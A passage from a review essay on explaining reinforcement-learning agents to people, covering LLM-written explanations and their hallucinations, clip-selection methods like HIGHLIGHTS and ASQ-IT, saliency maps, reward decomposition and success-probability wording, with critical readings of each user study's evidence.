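All three differences are statistically significant in both versions. If the main text is right, people did worse with the template than with no explanation, and the benefit depended on the language model's wording. If the appendix is right, the template helped a good deal and the language model improved on it. A team deciding whether to use a language model would want to know which version is correct.

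In both versions, people seem to have done worse with text based on past states and actions than with no explanation. This would make sense if the language model had assumed a rescue here too. Participants were instructed to base their predictions on the explanation, so a false account of the robot's strategy would have misled those who did.

The study found no significant difference in prediction accuracy between path explanations and the expert's text. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the test used only the 16 cases in which one type led to a correct answer and the other didn't.

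When participants compared explanations side by side, they preferred the expert's text to the path explanations, and the path explanations to the template. Text based on past states and actions led to far worse predictions than path explanations did, but participants had no significant preference between the two. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a robot with a different strategy.

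Participants also marked any false statements they noticed. Their marks were not significantly related to the real hallucinations, which also had no significant effect on their predictions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, but their estimate is imprecise. The odds ratio linking real and perceived hallucinations was 1.62, and the reported standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 10. That interval is too wide to establish whether users can catch errors, so the study doesn't justify relying on them to do so.

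### Is "faithful enough" good enough?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such an explanation is not guaranteed to reflect the agent's real decision process. They argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and that how faithful that is depends on its purpose and audience. People use rough mental models to predict what pets and other people will do, and these models work well enough for making plans.

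This is a reasonable defence if the purpose is to predict a robot's next move. A co-worker who correctly expects the robot to enter the next room can stay out of its way, even if the explanation gave the wrong reason. The co-worker also soon sees whether the prediction was right and can adjust.

The defence is weaker when users get no such feedback, because an explanation may make them more confident without making them more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The task involved a language model's answers, so the figures may not apply to robots.

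People also tend to want explanations when an agent has surprised them, which is when a language model's assumptions are most likely to be wrong. GPT-4 explained the behavior of robots that were searching by saying they were rescuing victims, because rescuing was the sensible thing to do. If a fault made a rescue robot pass victims by, this kind of explanation would hide the fault.

Finding a fault also requires the actual cause, because an operator who relied on a false one would adjust the wrong thing. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) compared language models with a method that calculates causes, for robots whose controllers are readable trees of conditions and actions. The language models consistently gave reasons that were not causes: changing the factor they named would not have produced the behaviour the user asked about. The smaller model almost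 always included at least one hallucinated reason.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, point out that understanding an agent can mean being able to repair it as well as being able to predict its behavior. They plan to give a language model a broken agent and an explanation method, let the model try to repair the agent, and score the method by how well the repaired agent performs. They have not yet published results.

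An explanation can be completely faithful to a policy and still not be useful for repairs. For example, one of the planned faults is a temperature sensor in a data centre that reads 5°C too high. A decision path with the test "the temperature is high" would be faithful to the cooling agent's policy and would help people predict it, but a technician who relied on it would check the cooling instead of the sensor.

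### Newer language models

The 2025 study used the language models GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, which all date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than the best models at the end of 2026. Zhang and colleagues expected explanations to improve as language models did. Later studies have changed the set-up instead of repeating the comparison, so they test this expectation only indirectly.

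In a workshop paper from August 2026, *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explain why learned agents had failed, using raw records of the states and actions before each failure. For the moon-landing task, they also tried a prompt that removed the task's name and reversed the description of the state. With that prompt, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 were less correct but more concise, while those from DeepSeek-R1 were more correct.

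This suggests that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relied partly on prior knowledge of a well-known task, much as GPT-4 relied on assumptions about rescues. Other causes are possible, because removing the name also removes legitimate information, the differences were modest, and GPT-5 scored all the explanations, including its own. No prompt contained a decision path and no users took part, so it is still unclear whether a path would help a model like GPT-5.

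In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4-turbo, another older model, for a global explanation without using a tree. A program turned the states and actions from up to 50 runs into sentences, which the language model summarised. Graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. When they compared the two, the language model's summaries scored 84 per cent for precision, so roughly a sixth of their content lacked the students' support. Some of that content may have been true, since the language model's input covered more of the agent's behaviour than the video did. But every student rejected the language model's claim that one agent frequently checked for walls.

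Of 192 users, 75.5 per cent preferred these summaries to videos of the agent's most important moments. The summaries did not make users significantly better at picking out the right agent from three videos, although for one agent they made users more confident. Admoni (2026) notes in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to tell whether it is faithful.

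Other teams have changed what the language model works from, or how it learns to explain. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), the model queries a traffic simulator, for example to find out what a car would have done if another car had not merged. Querying the simulator made the explanations more correct for every model tested. The accuracy of goal predictions based on the explanations rose from about 24 to 46 per cent for four models. Unlike a decision path, a simulator can test whether something was a cause, but many workplaces don't have a simulator.

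*Translate Policy to Language* describes training the explaining model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that estimates how people would judge each explanation. Zhang and colleagues' participants were lenient towards explanations that didn't fit the robot, so a reward based on human judgement could teach a model to be convincing without being accurate.

### Checking the text before anyone reads it

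If users can't be relied on to notice false statements, the system has to keep those statements from reaching them. Terra and colleagues do this by using the language model only to parse the question. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) lets the model write the answer but checks it against fixed rules.

Klymenko's system explains unexpected sensor readings in industrial equipment. Conventional detection software classifies the cause as the process, the instrument, the data connection or undetermined. A small language model puts this classification into words. A program then checks, among other things, that the text names the same cause, that every number in it appears in the evidence, and that the recommended next step suits the cause. If the text fails any check, the operator gets template text instead.

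Four language models wrote 1,300 explanations, of which 1,296 passed the rule check. Klymenko read 50 of these and judged 46 to be faithful. Most of the other four described growing noise in a sensor as a constant bias, a mistake that the rules don't cover. Two explanations also passed that said an instrument had been stuck for 40 seconds, when the 40 seconds in the evidence was the time between the alarm and the decision.

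The same models did much worse when they had to find the cause themselves. They were right in 47 to 59 per cent of incidents when given the detectors' evidence, and in 5 to 41 per cent when given only the raw readings. The detectors were right in 90 per cent. With only the raw readings, two of the models attributed almost every incident to the instrument. All four models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the strongest current models might do better.

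Similar checks would suit decision paths. A program could confirm that an explanation mentions only rooms that appear in the path and describes them correctly. It could not confirm that the engineer is "prioritising exploration", because that is an inference from the whole path and does not appear in any single test. Someone would have to check that claim against what the robot does next.

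## Showing selected examples of the agent's behaviour

Watching a robot is the most direct way to check a claim about it, but much of what it does is uneventful. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. Someone who watches the whole recording may stop paying attention before anything informative happens. A policy summary is a small set of recorded moments chosen to show how the agent behaves. Some of the summaries that Saulières reviews list milestones the agent tries to reach, but most of the methods below show short video clips. A summary is a global explanation that states no rule, so viewers have to draw their own conclusions.

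### Scoring moments by what is at stake

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir developed, looks for states in which the choice of action matters most. It scores each state s by the gap between its largest and smallest Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A turn in a city has a low score if the driver could take the next one instead and arrive at about the same time. A motorway exit has a high score because missing it means a long detour.

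The robot on the six squares can act in four states, and its Q-values give these scores:

| Square | Largest Q-value | Smallest Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 (east) | 6 (south) | 2 |
| Top middle | 9 (east) | 7 (south or west) | 2 |
| Bottom left | 7 (north or east) | 6 (south or west) | 1 |
| Bottom middle | 8 (north) | −11 (east) | 19 |

The robot can waste a move or two anywhere, but it can fall down the stairs only from the bottom middle square. A summary of one clip would show that square, provided the robot passes through it.

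The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps the highest-scoring moments found so far, replacing the lowest of them whenever a new moment scores higher. Viewers learn little from a single frame, so the algorithm also saves the steps around each moment. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 steps each, taken from 50 simulated games, with 10 of the 40 steps after the chosen moment. They also required a gap of 50 steps between clips so that clips from the same game wouldn't overlap.

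### Keeping out near-duplicates

That gap doesn't stop the summary from repeating similar moments from different games. Suppose the grid robot makes two identical runs, going east from the bottom left square, then north, then east into the charger. The summary has room for two clips, and the gap is zero because the route is so short. During the first run, HIGHLIGHTS saves the bottom left square, which scores 1, and the bottom middle square, which scores 19. It then replaces the bottom left with the top middle, which scores 2. On the second run, the bottom middle square scores 19 again and replaces the top middle, so both clips now show the same square. More runs won't change this, because no other square can score more than 19.

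A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment only with the most similar saved moment, and replaces that moment if the new one scores higher. This requires a measure of distance between states, which on the grid can be the distance between squares. The top middle square is closest to the bottom middle square, and its score of 2 is lower than 19, so it isn't saved. On the second run, the bottom left and bottom middle squares can only tie with their own earlier clips, so the summary ends up with one clip of each. This summary is more varied, although it includes a square that scores 1 and leaves out one that scores 2.

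*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that works from a finished recording. This version goes through the recorded moments in order of importance and skips any that are too similar to one it has already chosen. If "too similar" means on the same square, it would choose the bottom middle square of the grid and then the top middle one. None of these versions can show a state the agent never reached. The robot never stood on the top left square in these runs, so a viewer learns nothing about what it would do there.

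### Telling a strong agent from a weak one

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents that had learned to play Ms. Pacman over 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Online workers watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, 40 workers saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and the first clips the agent produced. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of middle difficulty, the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The first clips misled some workers. They seem to have shown the best agent taking risks early in the game, and these workers concluded that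 it would soon be caught.

A second experiment, with 48 workers, confirmed the advantage over random clips, with odds 3.1 times as high for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents. When workers explained their choices for that pair, they often mentioned seeing the weaker agent get caught or the stronger one eat ghosts.

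Workers' confidence didn't reliably rise with their accuracy. For the 400-game and 2,000-game agents in the first experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

### Adding saliency maps

A clip shows what an agent did but not what information it used. Huber and colleagues tried to show both by overlaying clips with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influenced each action. They trained three neural-network agents on the Atari version of Ms. Pacman. One was rewarded for the normal score, another only for eating power pills, and the third for the normal score with a penalty for being caught.

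The 133 online workers in the study each saw one of four kinds of summary. They selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose the higher-scoring agent from each pair.

| Measure | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Score for selecting the right objects | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
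| Satisfaction in the strategy task (1–5) | 3.17 | 3.63 | 3.12 | 3.52 |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips selected the right objects more often, with or without maps. Their advantage in choosing the better agent was significant only without maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to any of these measures.

The maps may have helped in one comparison. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, people's descriptions of the strategies scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.088). More of the people with maps noticed that the agents relied on the area immediately around Pacman. But fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, highlighting spread across the screen meant that the agent hadn't yet learned which information was important, but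 some people took it as the sign of a good agent that considered a lot of information.

### Where the importance score goes wrong

Huber and colleagues had to change the score before using it because the smallest Q-value in a state can be arbitrary. An agent learns little about actions it rarely tries, and two of their three agents were clearly biased against some of the game's nine joystick actions.

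The same thing can happen on the grid. Suppose the robot has never tried going east from the bottom middle square or north from the top middle one, so both Q-values are still zero, their starting value. The bottom middle square, which is beside the stairwell, then scores 8, and the top middle square, where nothing bad can happen, now outranks it with 9.

Their solution was to subtract the second-largest Q-value instead of the smallest. This avoids the most unreliable values, but the score now measures how clearly one action is the best, whether or not a mistake would be a disaster. With the correct Q-values, the bottom middle square would score 8 − 7 = 1, because bumping into the south wall is nearly as good as going north. Both top squares would also score 1, so the stairwell would no longer stand out. Similarly, if "left" and "up-left" have the same effect and are the two best actions,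 the score is close to zero even when every other action is fatal.

Amir and Amir also point out that the agent's own Q-values determine which situations count as important. A poorly trained agent's Q-values may give low importance to situations that would worry a person, so the agents that most need checking may get the least useful summaries. One remedy they suggest is to combine the scores of several agents. Hand-written controllers have no Q-values, so they need some other score.

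A high HIGHLIGHTS score also doesn't mean that the agent is behaving well. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, averaged the score over whole runs of a simulated moon landing, using runs from every stage of training. The five top-ranked runs all lasted until the 1,000-step time limit and earned an average reward of 117. This may be because a lander that drifts about without landing spends a long time in states where a wrong move would greatly reduce its reward. When they multiplied each state's score by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, the new top five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. The second ranking is useful for finding successful runs, but a summary should usually show failures as well. Clifford and colleagues did not test either ranking on users.

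Even with perfect Q-values, the score favours dramatic moments. If the grid robot passed the stairwell in only one run out of a hundred, HIGHLIGHTS would still show that moment first, and the viewer couldn't tell that it was rare. Amir and Amir found that participants sometimes based their choice on a single event, and recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. Random clips might be more informative for a co-worker who wants to know what a robot does on an ordinary day.

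The viewer also has to guess why the agent acted as it did. A clip of the robot going north beside the stairwell could show a robot that avoids stairs, or one that ignores them and is heading for the charger. To tell which, the viewer needs a clip of a situation in which the two policies would lead to different actions.

### Choosing examples that reveal the reward

The teaching approach assumes that people watch a robot, infer what it gains and loses by its actions, and use this to predict what it will do elsewhere. Researchers use the term "inverse reinforcement learning" for inferring reward from behaviour. The approach therefore picks demonstrations from which a learner could infer the robot's reward.

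It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of moves and the number of muddy squares crossed. Each demonstration rules out the weights that would have made a different route better. In a constructed example, the robot loses one point for each move and an extra m points for each muddy square, and the learner doesn't know m. If the robot makes two extra moves to avoid one muddy square, m must be at least 2. If it drives through a muddy square when the way round would take four extra moves, m can't be more than 4. Together, these two clips narrow m to between 2 and 4, which no number of clips on dry ground could do.

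Narayan's thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (May 2025) describes how a system can choose such clips for a particular learner. The system keeps many guesses about the weights the learner might believe in. After each demonstration or test answer, it lowers the probability of guesses that don't fit. It can then select a demonstration that would correct a likely misconception, moving from easier trade-offs to harder ones.

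Narayan's own study used one fixed series of lessons and tested two techniques from classroom teaching. One was self-explanation, in which learners explain their reasoning. The other was erroneous examples, in which they see a wrong answer, explain the error and correct it. The wrong answers were mainly the most common mistakes people had made in an earlier study with the same lessons.

The 39 participants learned about two grid-world robots. One is a taxi that delivers a package, and the other can save energy by riding a skateboard. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and recharge stations so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Everyone watched the same demonstrations and then took practice tests with feedback. In these tests, 14 people only predicted the robot's route, 13 also explained their prediction, and 12 fixed an incorrect example. All of them took a final test straight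 afterwards, and 30 came back for another one 24 to 36 hours later.

The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The three groups did not differ significantly on the immediate test (p = 0.53) or the delayed one (p = 0.87), or in how hard they found the learning. Between the two tests, the average number of correct routes rose in the self-explanation and erroneous-example groups and fell in the control group. Narayan takes this to suggest that both techniques help people remember a policy, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.59). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group didn't come back for the delayed test, so those who did may have been the more motivated learners. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

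The written explanations are more informative. Two coders sorted 363 of them by the kind of reasoning they contained. Of the 25 people who had to write explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about the downsides and trade-offs of the robot's actions, for example that a detour to a recharge station would use more energy than it gained. Only 2 mainly copied earlier demonstrations, 4 mostly restated the task, 3 mostly said how confident or confused they were, and 1 fitted none of these categories. Those who reasoned about downsides and trade-offs generally did best on the tests.

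This supports the assumption behind the teaching approach for many learners, although the lessons were about trade-offs and may have encouraged that kind of reasoning. The other ten people reasoned in ways the approach doesn't model. Huber and colleagues preferred HIGHLIGHTS-DIV partly because earlier research had found that people infer policies differently in different contexts.

### Letting the user ask for clips

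Someone looking for a particular fault may not care which clips show the highest stakes or teach the most. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users describe the clips they want to see. They use drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. In a motorway simulation, for instance, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4.

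The menus contain expert-written predicates, much like those in Hayes and Shah's method. The system turns the user's choices into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens "next", "always" or "eventually". It then searches forwards through the log for the end of a matching sequence, and backwards from there to find where the sequence began. The system needs no Q-values or other access to the policy's workings.

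In the first of two studies, 40 people without training in logic matched queries to clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent of participants answered correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of", or from misunderstanding the condition on the middle of the clip.

In the second study, 13 graduate students tried to find what triggered a fault in a driving agent. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it began trying to hit other cars. The students first watched two videos and proposed a trigger. Eight then checked their proposal with ASQ-IT, and five with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.88 in the ASQ-IT group and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group. Four of the eight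 ASQ-IT users and one of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users gave the exact trigger in their final answers.

The groups were very small and the HIGHLIGHTS group started well ahead, so some of this convergence could be chance. The students' comments also help explain it. HIGHLIGHTS users complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed to rule out an idea, and that many clips showed the moments close to a crash but not what caused it. Stakes are highest just before a collision, but the cause of a fault can come much earlier.

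ASQ-IT also shows a biased sample, because it returns only clips that match the query. One student asked for clips in which the car reached lane 1, hoping to see whether it would get there or crash on the way. The experimenter had to explain that failed attempts wouldn't appear. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview, then using queries to investigate particular behaviour.

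### Showing what changed after an update

When a policy changes, the user needs to know whether the new version is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (October 2025) tested ways to show this in *Assessing Policy Updates*. The 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a grid world, and corrected its mistakes. After each of five rounds, the system offered an updated policy. It picked a candidate that best matched the person's corrections from six policies trained in advance, rather than retraining the agent.

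| Condition | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message; the update took effect automatically |
| Same board | 62 | Old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies on a board chosen at random |
| High-contrast board | 73 | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most |

People then chose which policy to keep, except in the notice-only condition, where they couldn't refuse an update. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score across 18 boards. People who saw the high-contrast board did best. The notice-only group's result is just the share of updates that helped, 65 per cent.

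The groups differed most clearly when the update had made the agent worse. In these cases, people who saw the high-contrast board chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the same board again. An update can fix the mistake a person has just corrected and cause new ones elsewhere, and replaying the same board shows only the fix. The same-board group was better at judging whether an update had helped on that one board, and when it had, they were right 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for the high-contrast group.

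The high-contrast group also ended up with better agents, averaging 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the notice-only group. Yet overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three kinds of demonstration. People rated the same-board clips higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, even though those clips were less reliable for judging whether the change was an improvement.

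The statistical tests appear to treat each person's choices as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The system also used the same scoring rule to find the high-contrast board that defined the right answer, so it could have calculated which policy was better without human judges. People are most needed as judges when nobody has managed to write their preferences down as a score. A system would then have to select boards another way, such as by looking for places where the two policies act differently, and this study didn't test how well that would work.

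## Explaining why a learned agent chose one action

A video clip of the grid robot going north beside the stairwell shows the choice but not the reason. The Q-values explain more. From the bottom middle square, north scores 8 and east scores −11, so the robot goes north. That fully accounts for how it chose, but most people would then ask what the 8 and the −11 consist of. Researchers have tried answering with the inputs that affected the choice, the rewards behind it, the chance of success, or a change in the situation that would have led to a different action.

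### Marking the inputs that matter

The commonest way to make a saliency map is to disturb the input and see which parts affect the network's output most:

1. Run the network on the state s and note its output, for example Q(s, a).
2. Blur one patch of the image, which gives a slightly different state s′.
3. Run the network again. The size of the difference between Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a) is the saliency of that patch.
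4. Repeat this for every patch, and give the patches with the largest differences the brightest colours.

Other versions calculate how steeply the output changes with each pixel, mask whole objects, or read off the attention weights that some networks compute.

A patch can be bright even if disturbing it doesn't change the agent's choice, for example when blurring it lowers the value of every action by 5. SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a variant that Puri and colleagues applied to a chess-playing agent, deals with this by looking for disturbances that affect the chosen action in particular.

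*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, points out another limit. Saliency maps explain an action only through the input, which suits a classifier making one isolated decision better than an agent pursuing a goal. The grid robot is an extreme case because its state is just the square it stands on. The stairwell is the reason not to go east, but it isn't part of the input, so no saliency map could highlight it.

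The best-known objection to saliency maps is that they suggest causes nobody has established. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used the maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

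Atrey and colleagues' main example is Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Trained agents are famous for opening a tunnel through the wall and sending the ball behind it. In one saliency map the area around the tunnel is bright, which might mean that the agent is aiming there. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. To test this, they used a version of the game whose state they could edit and moved the tunnel by mirroring the bricks, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. The bright area did not follow the tunnel in either case.

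Part of the problem is that blurring produces images the game could never produce, and a network's response to such an image may mean very little. Editing the game avoids this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a form that an edit could refute, such as "object X is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise Y, which makes it do Z". They consider saliency maps good for generating hypotheses but poor for drawing conclusions.

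The maps have worked in cases where researchers already knew the answer. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes a study by Greydanus and colleagues of an agent that had overfitted to a hint added to its input. The agent performed well, and the maps revealed that it was relying on the hint. A developer who suspects such a shortcut while debugging therefore has good reason to make a map. This case is easier than the tunnel because the hint, unlike aiming, is a feature of the input.

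### Splitting the Q-value into named rewards

Reward decomposition explains a choice by what the agent expects to gain and lose. Before training, the designer sorts the rewards into named types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type c. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

On the six-square grid the types could be the cost of moving, the charger and the stairwell. For the robot on the bottom middle square, the two actions break down like this:

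| Part of the Q-value | North | East | North minus east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Charger | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Stairwell | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Total | 8 | −11 | +19 |

The charger and the stairwell count equally in favour of north, and the extra move counts slightly against it, so the robot is both avoiding the stairs and heading for the charger. The reason depends on which action north is compared with. If the user asks why the robot didn't go west, which scores 6, the answer is that going west takes two more moves. The charger contributes 10 to both actions, and the stairwell contributes nothing to either.

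After each move, the agent corrects every part separately:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)]

Here r_c is the reward of type c, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. Every part has to use the same a′. If each part used the action that maximized its own value, the parts would be based on different future actions and would no longer add up to the value of one policy.

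This learning rule, called SARSA, estimates the value of how the agent behaves during training, including the random moves it makes to explore. A grid robot that sometimes moves at random would therefore learn a small stairwell penalty even for going north, and would keep that penalty after the random moves stopped. The bars would then show a danger that the finished policy never runs into.

### Bars and maps together

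Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested both methods in a simple strategy game they had built. At each decision the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of the map. It had learned with six reward types, such as damage to an enemy fort and damage to a friendly one. The explanation had 24 reward bars, one for each reward type in each quadrant, and each bar had its own five saliency maps. The researchers made the maps by changing properties of objects, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30 per cent. These changes mean something in the game, which partly answers the objection to blurred pixels, but the maps still show only what the agent's estimates are sensitive to.

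The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none had studied computer science or taken an AI course. Each participant saw reward bars, saliency maps, both, or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did along with any explanation assigned to them. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

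Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that people needed the combination, because one group can pass a significance threshold and another miss it even when the two differ little from each other. When the groups were pooled, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The evidence is stronger for the bars, though the maps may also have helped.

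The descriptions support the same conclusion. This agent had the SARSA side effect of expecting heavy penalties for hitting friendly forts, although after training it seemed never to attack one unless it had no other option. All eight people who noticed that it overestimated these penalties had seen reward bars. Ten of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps, but about half of all participants had seen them, so chance alone would give seven or eight.

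Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied from one decision to the next, and participants showed no sign of learning. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both kinds of explanation did worst and the control group did best. At one of these, a control participant predicted correctly by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with bars and maps tried to weigh the agent's own health, friend-or-enemy status and enemy strength, and predicted wrongly. Seeing both also added more time than the bars and the maps had added separately, and that group accounted for 63 per cent of the cases in which people ran out of time. At four other decisions, at least three quarters of the control group were right without any explanation, so Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations only on request.

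### Comparing two routes

Reward decomposition requires an agent that learned its Q-values in parts. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra models beside it, which they call influence predictors. There is one for each source of reward, and it learns from the agent's own experience:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

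The predictor uses only its own reward and drops the minus sign from penalties, so its value measures how strongly a goal or danger influences a given state. Its main difference from reward decomposition is that it assumes the next action is the one leading most directly to that goal or danger, even if the agent would act differently.

When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the system simulates both the agent's route and the route the user suggested to the end. It then averages each predictor along each route and uses a template to put the differences into words, such as "going up feels safer". A planner can answer the same kind of question by computing the user's alternative plan.

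The grid shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the robot goes north from the bottom left square and the user asks why it didn't go east. With γ at 0.5, the setting Alabdulkarim and colleagues used for their grid-world predictors, the stairwell's influence is 10 on the bottom middle square, 5 on the bottom left and top middle squares, and 2.5 on the top left. It averages 4.2 along the robot's route and 6.7 along the user's. The charger's influence averages 5.8 on both routes, so the system leaves it out, and its explanation is that going east passes through a region influenced by the stairwell and that north feels safer. But both routes score 7, so the best policy could take either. The influence values correctly show that the user's route passes closer to the stairwell, but the explanation presents this as the robot's reason for going north.

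How often this happens with real agents depends on how well the predictors match the policy. In a grid world, subtracting the negative influences from the positive ones and taking the best action gave the agent's actual choice 72 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 83 per cent where the influences were stronger, covering at least a fifth of the grid. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, agreement was 73 per cent. The combined predictors also came within about 3 per cent of the agent's estimates of how good each Crafter state was, but an error of that size can be larger than the gap between two options. In one grid-world example, the agent's average Q-values for the two routes were 9.84 and 9.66, a difference of about 2 per cent.

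The first user study had 81 participants. They watched an agent that could go up or down to reach a green square, on a map where one kind of coloured shape was dangerous. The software rigged the first prediction so that everybody got it wrong. After seeing either an explanation or only the correct answer, participants made two more predictions.

| Explanation | Both predictions right | Called it useful | Understandability (1–5) |
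|---|---|---|---|
| Influence predictors, in a sentence | 86% | 81% | 4.38 |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 67% | 48% | 3.28 |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 63% | 32% | 3.00 |
| Correct answer only | 55% | – | – |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows of predictions was significant. The sentence also had an advantage that had little to do with the predictors. It named the dangerous shape, for example "the dangerous blue obstacles", so anyone who remembered that could answer the next two questions.

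In the second, harder study, 96 participants saw an agent called Jade look for a diamond in Crafter, with 15 predictors for things such as collecting wood and losing health. The researchers swapped the game's pictures, so that trees became rocks and zombies became ducks, to stop participants from relying on what they knew about Minecraft. The explanations listed what Jade would prioritise after each of two choices. Among participants who saw them, correct predictions rose from 41 to 72 per cent. The rate stayed at 28 per cent for those who saw the agent's numerical values, and fell from 38 to 34 per cent for those who saw only the correct answer.

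This is the better evidence of the two, since neither comparison group improved. People who had read the influence explanations were also much better at ranking what influenced Jade's decision, but the explanation had just described that same decision, so the ranking tested reading more than understanding. One participant who answered everything correctly still complained of not knowing Jade's goal.

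### Giving the chance of success

A robot can also justify an action by how likely it is to work. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, describe three ways to get the number. The robot can keep a record of its moves and work out what share of them belonged to successful runs. It can learn the probability alongside its Q-values, with the same kind of update but with a reward of 1 for success and nothing for anything else. Or it can estimate the probability from the Q-value itself:

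P ≈ 1 + ½ log₁₀ (Q(s, a) / R)

Here R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the result is cut off at 0 and 1.

The third method needs no extra memory, but it only rescales the Q-value. If γ is 0.9, a reward that is certain to arrive 22 steps later has a Q-value of about a tenth of the reward, which the formula converts to a 50 per cent chance of success. A user would take that to mean the robot fails half the time.

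Cruz and colleagues showed online workers four robots in eight situations and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how useful an explanation of each action was. Each explanation gave either a Q-value or a probability, chosen at random. They recruited 228 people and kept the responses of the 183 who had not rushed.

| Self-rated knowledge of machine learning | People | Q-value wording | Probability wording |
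|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–2) | 84 | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High (8–10) | 22 | 7.33 | 8.36 |

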